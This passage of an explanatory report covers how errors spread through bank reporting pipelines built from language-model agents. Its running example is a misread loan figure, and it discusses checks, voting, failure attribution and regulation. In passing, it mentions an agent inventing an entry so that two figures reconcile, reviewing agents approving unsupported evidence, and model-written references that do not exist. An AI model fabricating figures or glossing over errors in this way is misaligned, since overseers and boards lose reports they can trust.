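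Accountants have an old rule for such differences: if the difference is divisible by 9, look for swapped digits. A number whose last two digits are *a* and *b* ends in 10*a* + *b*. Swapping them gives 10*b* + *a*, and the difference is

(10*a* + *b*) − (10*b* + *a*) = 9(*a* − *b*)

Dividing 27 by 9 gives 3, so the swapped digits differ by 3. They must be the last two digits, because a swap further to the left would change the number by a multiple of 90. The pipeline's total is too low, so the wrong entry must end in a smaller digit followed by a larger one. Of 412, 269 and 95, only 269 fits.

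The rule is only a hint, since one in nine whole numbers is divisible by 9 anyway. Entering 95 as 950 also produces a difference divisible by 9 (855), while misreading 296 as 298 produces a difference of 2, which the rule would miss. Bookkeepers developed the rule for human copying mistakes, and language models may misread numbers in other ways.

Reconciliation can catch errors whatever their cause, such as a misread digit, a missing loan or a wrong currency. But it fails if the two figures share a source. If finance had loaded its ledger from the extracting agent's table, both totals would be 776. A €10 million loan that two subsidiaries both report would probably be in both totals too. A generous tolerance also weakens the check, and 5% would let the €27 million error through.

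Much of the effort goes into explaining harmless differences between figures, such as those that arise when two departments use different definitions. An agent can help look for the reason two figures differ, but it should not be able to change either one, because it might invent an entry to make them match.

### Questions between agents

An agent can ask for missing information instead of guessing. Lin and colleagues built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and how to word it. They trained it first on examples from a larger model, then by trial and error, rewarding questions that settled a problem and penalising repeated ones.

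The researchers added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model. Average accuracy on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points from a starting level of 78% to 80%, so the number of wrong answers fell by about a sixth. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, the gain was 4.4 to 4.7 points. On a set of school mathematics problems, AgentAsk took 8% more time and cost 5% more than the system without questions, while GPT-5 took 29% more time and cost 34% more.

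A single question from AgentAsk settled 82.5% of data gaps and 75.4% of corrupted signals, but only 58.3% of referential drift and 49.5% of capability gaps. A problem counted as settled if AgentAsk did not need to ask again, so the figures may include problems that received a confident but wrong reply.

In the loan example, AgentAsk might well ask whether the 95 is in euros, but it would have no obvious reason to ask about the 269. Even if it did, the reply would help only if the extracting agent checked the return again. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that questions cannot remove errors caused by a flaw within an agent, such as a hallucination.

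### Voting on every step

Meyerson and colleagues used voting to complete a task of more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Each agent made a single move. It received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For every move, the system kept collecting answers until one was *k* votes ahead of all the others. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and only one wrong answer competes with it, the wrong one wins with probability

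1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ)

The table shows how quickly errors disappear if each answer is right 99.9% of the time.

| Required lead (*k*) | Chance that the vote is wrong | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three and used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model even in 2025. The system needed more than three million model calls, at least three for each move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

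The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Every prompt contained the strategy and all the information the agents needed, so they did not have to plan. Each move had one correct answer in a fixed format, so software could count identical votes. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long task.

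Mistakes were also mostly random. In a trial, the model attempted each of 10,000 moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. Some moves were exceptions, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, so the system discarded any answer above 750 tokens.

Copying a loan from a return has some of the same advantages, because there is one right answer and software can compare the votes. Summaries are harder to vote on, since two good ones rarely use the same words.

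Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a smudge on a scan makes the model read 296 as 269 in 60% of attempts. More votes then make the bank more confident in the wrong figure, which wins 77% of the time with a required lead of three votes and 98% of the time with a lead of ten.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A bank could try to avoid this problem by using a different model for each vote, or by having a second model review the first one's work. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by counting how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

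| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company were more likely to share errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when the researchers controlled for company and other similarities. Upgrading both the writing agent and the reviewing agent may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that both models make.

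These percentages cover only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, so they are not escape rates. Such questions offer just a few wrong answers, some of which may be especially tempting, while two models that misread a number can differ in many more ways. But a reviewer can also miss an error without making it, because the wrong figure looks plausible.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect reviews. They used one model, the judge, to grade the others, with its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company.

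A simple formula shows why adding reviewers brings less and less benefit. Suppose a share *s* of errors gets past every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses a share *m* of the rest. The share that *n* reviewers all miss is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ⁿ

If *s* is 20% and *m* is 30%, one reviewer misses 44% of errors, two miss 27% and three miss 22%. However many reviewers the bank adds, they will miss at least 20%. Singh and Pawar's three handoff checks, which missed many of the same errors, followed a similar pattern. To get below 20%, the bank needs a different kind of check, such as a comparison with the finance department's ledger.

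Reviewers can also fail because they never look at the evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that settled on a confident probability because the later agents did not check whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case, agents criticising each other's work abandoned a correct minority view.

A second model is therefore more useful for reading the source independently than for reviewing the draft. Before relying on a model as a reviewer, a bank could plant errors in old reports and count how many the model finds. The bank should also count false alarms, which were common in Panda's test.

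### Human review

People can notice problems that don't show up in any field or total. An experienced credit officer may know, for example, that the €800 million limit also covers loans the bank has promised but not yet paid out. But carefully checking a report with 200 figures takes 100 minutes at 30 seconds per figure. A reviewer could check only eight figures in four minutes, the review time in Duke's prototype.

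Checking a random sample is quicker but often misses isolated errors. If one of 200 figures is wrong and a reviewer checks 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 10%. With ten wrong figures, the chance of finding at least one is about 66%. Random samples are useful for estimating the error rate across many reports but are a poor way to approve a single report.

Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. JPMorgan's model reviewers noticed the manual copying between spreadsheets, but the bank never fixed it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checks between components must bring problems to someone who can act on them, and that they cannot replace a check of the whole system. The paper argues this rather than measuring it, but the loan that two subsidiaries both report illustrates the second point, since each return can pass its own check even though the total is wrong.

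### Finding the step that went wrong

Once someone questions the loan report, staff can trace the words "within the limit" back to the misread 269 by comparing the sentence with its figures, the total with the table, and the table with the return. This is quick because the bank saved the inputs and outputs of each step, and each step has a clear right answer.

Logs from other multi-agent systems are usually messier. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed a classification from 150 logs and applied it to more than 1,600 from seven systems. It has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

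- System design issues, such as an agent that does not follow its role or a system with no rule for when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents, such as an agent that ignores another's input.
- Task verification problems, such as a missing or incorrect check of the result.

The reviewing agent's approval of the loan report would be a verification problem. The misread digit is harder to place, because the groups mainly concern how agents are set up, work together and check results. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove all these failures, according to a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

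The classification describes what kind of failure occurred but not which step caused it. Zhang and colleagues' Who&When benchmark (2025) tests whether a method can find that step. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the run succeed. In the loan example, the decisive error is the misreading, even though a better review would also have prevented the wrong report.

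Early results were poor. *AgenTracer* tested models of the Gemini 2.5 Pro generation and found that the accuracy of leading reasoning models was generally below 10%. Newer models also struggle if they simply examine a log one step at a time. In *ReCast* (2026), three models from 2026 found the right step in 11% to 32% of cases on Who&When and a similar benchmark.

The best methods first work out how the steps depend on each other. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used which earlier results, mark suspicious ones and trace their sources and effects. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings and answered five instead of six. Step 12 had retrieved a table that included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but step 16 left the film out of the comparison, and step 19 reported the wrong count. DeFA correctly identified step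 16 as the source of the error.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated numbers back through the log, so that the model reads only the relevant steps in detail. The table compares both methods with asking a model to read the whole log at once. It also includes Who&When Pro, with one planted error in each run, and LongRCA, a set of 1,140 much longer logs.

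| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | Whole log at once | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA | Whole log at once | 37.8% | 1.1% |
| LongRCA | CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The agent figures for Who&When Pro cover only 89 of the 300 runs. Finding the agent is usually easier than finding the step because a method can choose the wrong step but still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. In a chain of four agents, random guessing would name the right agent 25% of the time.

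The logs in LongRCA average 156 steps, and the models did not receive the correct answer to the task, although they did when Luo and colleagues tested them on Who&When. CoLFA, the most accurate method, came within five steps of the error in only 36% of cases, but it used only about 22,000 tokens per log, compared with 212,000 for the next most accurate method.

A search that repeatedly halves the log had 0% accuracy on LongRCA with one model and 3.5% with another. Such a search can find an error among 156 steps in eight decisions, but only if every decision picks the half that contains the error. If each decision is right 80% of the time, all eight are right only 17% of the time.

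Scores were much higher on Who&When Pro, even for the simplest method. Its planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones, and the correct answer is certain because *Who&When Pro* reports replaying a successful run exactly up to the point where it inserted the error. With natural failures, people can reasonably disagree about which step to blame. For example, if a coordinator's instructions mention only two of three subsidiaries and the extracting agent doesn't notice the omission, either agent's step could be called the cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that earlier studies' poor results mostly reflect benchmarks that accept only one.

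Diagnoses that are sometimes wrong can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues added DeFA's diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into instructions for future ones, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's usual method. Errors in a bank's fixed pipeline should be easier to diagnose than those in these logs, because programs can recalculate totals and compare numbers with their sources. Model-based diagnosis would be more useful where agents choose their own steps.

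### Testing a suspected cause

A failure may start at a different step from the one with the most obvious mistake. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces the information behind the final result backwards. A model then reads the relevant steps in order and marks where an error started, changed, passed on or disappeared. This separates the agent that made the error from the agents that only repeated it. The method found the right step more often than earlier methods did, by 3.5 and 4.4 percentage points on the two parts of the Who&When benchmark.

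Liao and colleagues also have a model judge whether correcting a suspected step would have prevented the failure, but they do not rerun the system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log cannot distinguish a cause from something that only coincided with the failure. For example, Cemri and colleagues often found verification problems in successful runs too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend rerunning the system from a saved point with only the suspected cause changed.

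In the loan example, staff would replace 269 with 296 in the saved table and rerun the later steps. If the new report put the bank over its limit, they would have good evidence that the misreading caused the wrong verdict. They would need to run the writing agent several times with each number, because its text varies from run to run.

A restored run may also differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulation where tools failed at random, using a fixed procedure instead of a language model. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too,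 every copy matched the original run.

None of these differences changed the final score, so they might not matter in practice. But they show why staff should rerun a saved report unchanged before rerunning it with a correction. If the unchanged rerun does not match the original, a difference after the correction is weaker evidence that the correction caused it. An exact match may be impossible with a model that runs on a supplier's computers.

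### Correcting everything that used the figure

After tracing the error back to 269, staff need to trace it forwards, because correcting the extracting agent's table does not change reports that have already copied a number from it. A separate list of groups over their limits would also omit this group, and a report on all corporate lending might be €27 million too low.

Searching the reports for 269 and 776 would miss some of these mistakes. "Rose modestly" and "within the limit" contain neither number, and the entry missing from the list of breaches left no text to find. A presentation that gives the total as "€0.8 billion" needs no correction, because both 776 and 803 round to that figure.

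Lineage gives a better list, especially if it links individual values. If it only shows which reports used the table, staff will also have to check reports that took only the first subsidiary's 412 from it. Links between values rule those reports out. Staff can stop tracing the error wherever it no longer changes anything, as with the rounded total, provided they record that they checked.

The same cause may have produced other errors. If the extracting agent misread 296 because of a poor scan, staff should check the other figures from that page. If the errors began after the supplier updated the model, every return the agent has read since then is suspect. Staff can use the record of model versions to find those returns.

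Rerunning the pipeline can introduce new mistakes, because the writing agent may change sentences that were correct. Staff should check every difference between the old and new versions. They should also confirm that 296 and 803 appear where they belong, since corrections in Singh and Pawar's experiment sometimes left gaps.

A corrected file does not undo decisions based on the earlier version. If the committee approved another €20 million loan to the group believing it had €24 million to spare, the bank would be €23 million over its limit once it paid out the loan. The people who received the report need to know which conclusion has changed, since they could easily overlook a replacement file with a new date.

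### Spending a limited checking budget

Suppose the bank can spend 15 minutes of staff time on the report about this group. The draft says that lending is €776 million, which is €24 million below the limit. An error of just over €24 million could hide a breach. €24 million is 5.8% of the first subsidiary's reported loan, 8.9% of the second's and 25% of the third's. A single misread or missing digit could cause an error that large in any of the loans, so it makes sense to check all three.

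Programs can do the repetitive checks, leaving staff to explain differences and judge meaning.

| Check | Who does it | Errors it could find |
|---|---|---|
| All three subsidiaries are present, with returns for the right quarter | Program | A missing loan or an outdated return |
| The total and the verdict follow from the table | Program | A wrong sum or a wrong statement about the limit |
| The total matches the finance department's ledger | Program, then a person if they differ | A misread digit, a missing loan or a wrong currency |
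| Each amount and its currency match the return | Person, about three minutes | The 269 or the dollar amount |
| The amounts have the same definition, and no loan appears twice | Person, about seven minutes | Promised loans left out, or a loan that two subsidiaries both report |
| Each explanation in the text has a source | Person, about five minutes | An invented reason such as "seasonal borrowing" |

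The times are rough guesses and assume that the report links each number to its cell. Without those links, finding the numbers in three long returns could take most of the 15 minutes. If the bank has no independent ledger, reading the three cells matters even more.

With hundreds of borrower groups, the bank cannot spend 15 minutes on each. It could reserve the human checks for groups whose reported total is within 10% of the limit, which here means €720 million or more. For a group with a reported total of €300 million, a single swapped pair of digits is unlikely to hide a breach. But an error can also lower the reported total enough to keep a group out of the human checks. If the third subsidiary's loan were missing, this group would show €708 million, although its true total is over the limit. The bank should therefore run the automatic checks for missing loans and differences from the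 ledger on every group.

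## Who answers for a report that agents produced?

If the loan report reaches the board with the wrong total, the bank and its managers have to answer for it. The agents have no legal duties, and the company that supplies the language model has promised nothing to the board or the regulator.

### Signatures and duties

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify every annual and quarterly report. They confirm that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material false statement, and that they are responsible for the controls behind it. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. Banks also file a quarterly financial report, known as the call report. At a national bank, the chief financial officer signs it and at least three directors attest to it.

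British banks must make a named senior manager responsible for the integrity of their financial information and regulatory reporting. When the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Senior managers may delegate work, but only to an "appropriate person", and they must oversee it effectively.

The law usually doesn't require anyone to sign an internal paper like the loan report. But BCBS 239 makes the board and senior management responsible for the bank's risk data, and regulators can fine a bank for weak controls, as they did with Citigroup.

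The law assigns these duties to the bank or to the holder of an office, so they do not move when the work is delegated. This was already true when chief financial officers relied on analysts and spreadsheets, before agents were available. If a supplier's model causes a loss, the bank may be able to claim compensation under its contract, but it still has to correct the report and deal with the regulator.

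Delegation changes what a manager needs to know. A finance chief who certified the €776 million in good faith would not have knowingly certified a false figure, but would also have vouched for the controls. Vouching for them is hard to defend if nobody ever compared the extracted figures with the returns. The manager does not have to read every return, but needs to know which checks exist, how many errors they miss and who deals with the warnings.

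How much checking counts as reasonable is less clear. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). In the opinion article *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that these findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects, and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability.

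### American guidance that leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026 three American regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

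The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would qualify, even though it ran on spreadsheets. Adding three loans would not, because the definition excludes simple arithmetic. The agent that reads the loans from the returns is also outside the guidance, because a footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

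Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool that the guidance does not cover, so a bank can't treat the exclusion as permission to run agents without controls. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of the law and against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management.

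An opinion article in American Banker (2026) objects that this leaves bankers to answer many questions about agents on their own. They could borrow some answers from the guidance, which advises banks to look at risk across models as well as within each one, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions. Common-cause errors are a problem for agents for the same reason. The guidance also describes "effective challenge", a critical review by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. An agent that reviews another agent's draft lacks that influence unless the bank lets it block the report.

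In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

### What examiners may ask

On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners to assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI, following an executive order. The framework is mostly about generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest.

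The framework suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the power the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. This comparison is harder to apply to a reporting pipeline, because the loan report's writing agent only drafts text, but the board may approve another loan because of that text. If the bank classified the agent by its task, the agent would probably get light controls. The framework's emphasis on consequences supports classifying the agent by the decision that depends on its text.

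*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a framework that lists data lineage among the things a bank's data governance may address. This includes data the system itself creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. Boards and senior managers may also name an accountable executive and an owner for each use. The framework creates no new requirements for banks and leaves their existing legal obligations unchanged.

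In June, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were now asking about AI in every routine examination, including how banks organise human review. The agencies were mainly gathering facts and had not required particular practices. By October, regulators were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

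State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to go further. Their position is the opposite of the federal agencies', which spent the year excluding agents from their guidance.

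### Europe and Singapore

The logging rules in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which do not normally include agents that produce internal risk reports. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and companies that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and those that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. An agent that adds up loans to a group of companies does neither. If a bank used AI to score mortgage applicants and other agents to report the totals, the rules would cover the scoring system but normally not the reporting agents.

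The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The date matters to banks that score individuals, but the loan report would fall outside the rules in either case.

A log that complies with the Act might still not be enough to trace a figure. The Act requires logs to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. A list of which agent ran and when could serve that purpose without linking 269 to a cell. The ECB's guide on risk data puts stronger pressure on large euro-area banks to record lineage, and it applies whether or not a bank uses AI.

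In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed broader guidelines on AI risk that cover all financial institutions and explicitly include generative AI and agents. The draft would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and assess the importance of each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. That assessment would determine the controls for each system, including human oversight and data management. Institutions would have 12 months to adapt once MAS issued the final version.

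MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider an institution's failure to follow them when it assesses the institution's risk. The draft would clearly cover the loan pipeline, while in the United States the bank would have to work out suitable controls from its general duties.

### Applying BCBS 239 to handoffs

The Basel Committee wrote its 2013 principles for banks' data in general, years before pipelines of language models existed. The table is an inference from that text, not guidance from the Committee or any supervisor.

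| Demand | At a handoff in the loan pipeline | Can a bank meet it as written? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare risk data with its sources | Check each extracted amount against the return | Yes |
| Use shared definitions | Give each amount a field for its definition | Yes |
| Capture all material risks | Reject a table with a missing subsidiary | Yes |
| Produce figures in time | Set a deadline that includes checks and reruns | Yes |
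| Document every process | Save instructions, model version, inputs and outputs | Needs interpretation: a general description does not show what happened in one run |
| Validate the bank's reporting capabilities independently | Test the extracting agent on returns with known answers | Needs interpretation: one correct run does not show that the next will be correct |
| Report accurately | Check the numbers and the verdict on the limit | Yes for numbers; wording needs interpretation because it varies |
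| Answer unplanned questions | Let agents combine the data in new ways | Needs interpretation if agents choose steps that nobody has tested |

For the demands that need interpretation, a bank could measure how often a step fails instead of asking whether it works. To be 95% confident that the extracting agent misreads fewer than 1% of figures, the bank needs about 300 test readings without a mistake, because an agent that misread exactly 1% would have only about a 5% chance of reading all 300 correctly (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the agent makes one mistake, the bank needs about 470 readings in total. The calculation assumes independent errors, so 300 figures from one clean page would not be a valid test. The bank would have to repeat the test after the supplier updated the model.

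For the wording, the bank could decide which facts must stay the same in every run. "Lending rose by €43 million" and "lending increased from €760 million to €803 million" would both be acceptable, but every version would have to state that the total is above the limit.

### Does a person in the loop control anything?

The OCC's framework distinguishes two forms of oversight. With a *human in the loop*, someone reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a *human on the loop*, someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

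In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Speakers at a Bloomberg event in the autumn said it was important to keep a human in the loop, though Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, asks how long that will last.

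An approval step may not provide much control. At four minutes per report, as in Duke's prototype, one person could approve about 100 reports in a seven-hour day, but would open a source document for few of them. Even reviewers who notice a problem may let it through, as JPMorgan's did. A bank might also count the approval as a safeguard and spend less on checks that work better. When something goes wrong, the approver may take the blame for a system that someone else designed.

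Without named approval, each team can assume that another has checked the figure, because the technology department runs the extracting agent, the risk department owns the limit and a reporting team sends out the paper. A person whose name is on the report has a reason to ask for links to the returns, and can refuse to sign without them. The board also knows whom to question afterwards. Accountability for "the system as a whole" can be so general that no one feels responsible for a particular report.

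The disagreement is partly about which decision a person should sign off on. An executive can answer for the pipeline's design, its error rate and the decision to keep using it, while another manager answers for releasing each report. Having a manager approve each release is worth the effort for a quarterly board report on lending near a limit, because there are few such reports and a mistake could be expensive. For thousands of routine reports, checking samples and monitoring error rates may be a better use of staff time. Monitoring alone would not protect the lending report, because a misread digit does not trigger an alert.

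Nobody appears to have measured whether named approval reduces errors in reports written by agents. Named approval probably helps only if approvers have time to check the report, access to its sources and the power to stop it. A bare statement that a human approved a document provides little accountability. For example, the OCC's own framework was prepared with the help of AI, and a footnote describes the content as "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human" without naming the person.

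### A partial refund in Australia

In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm had to answer for a faulty report it had produced for the government's employment department. The department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published it in July, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

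A corrected version in October removed 14 of the 141 references and disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte, whose name was on the report, had to correct it and return part of the money, even though a model had helped to write it. The refund settled matters between Deloitte and its client, but it could not show whether the recommendations were well supported. To judge that, a reader would need to know which findings had relied on the false references. The case offers no evidence about how errors spread between agents, because the false references are not known to have come from a chain of them.

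A reader who knew the field found the errors because the report was public. One reference credited a colleague of Rudge's with a book she had not written, on a subject outside her specialism. A bank's internal risk report has no such outside readers, so the bank has to find the false reference or the misread 269 itself.
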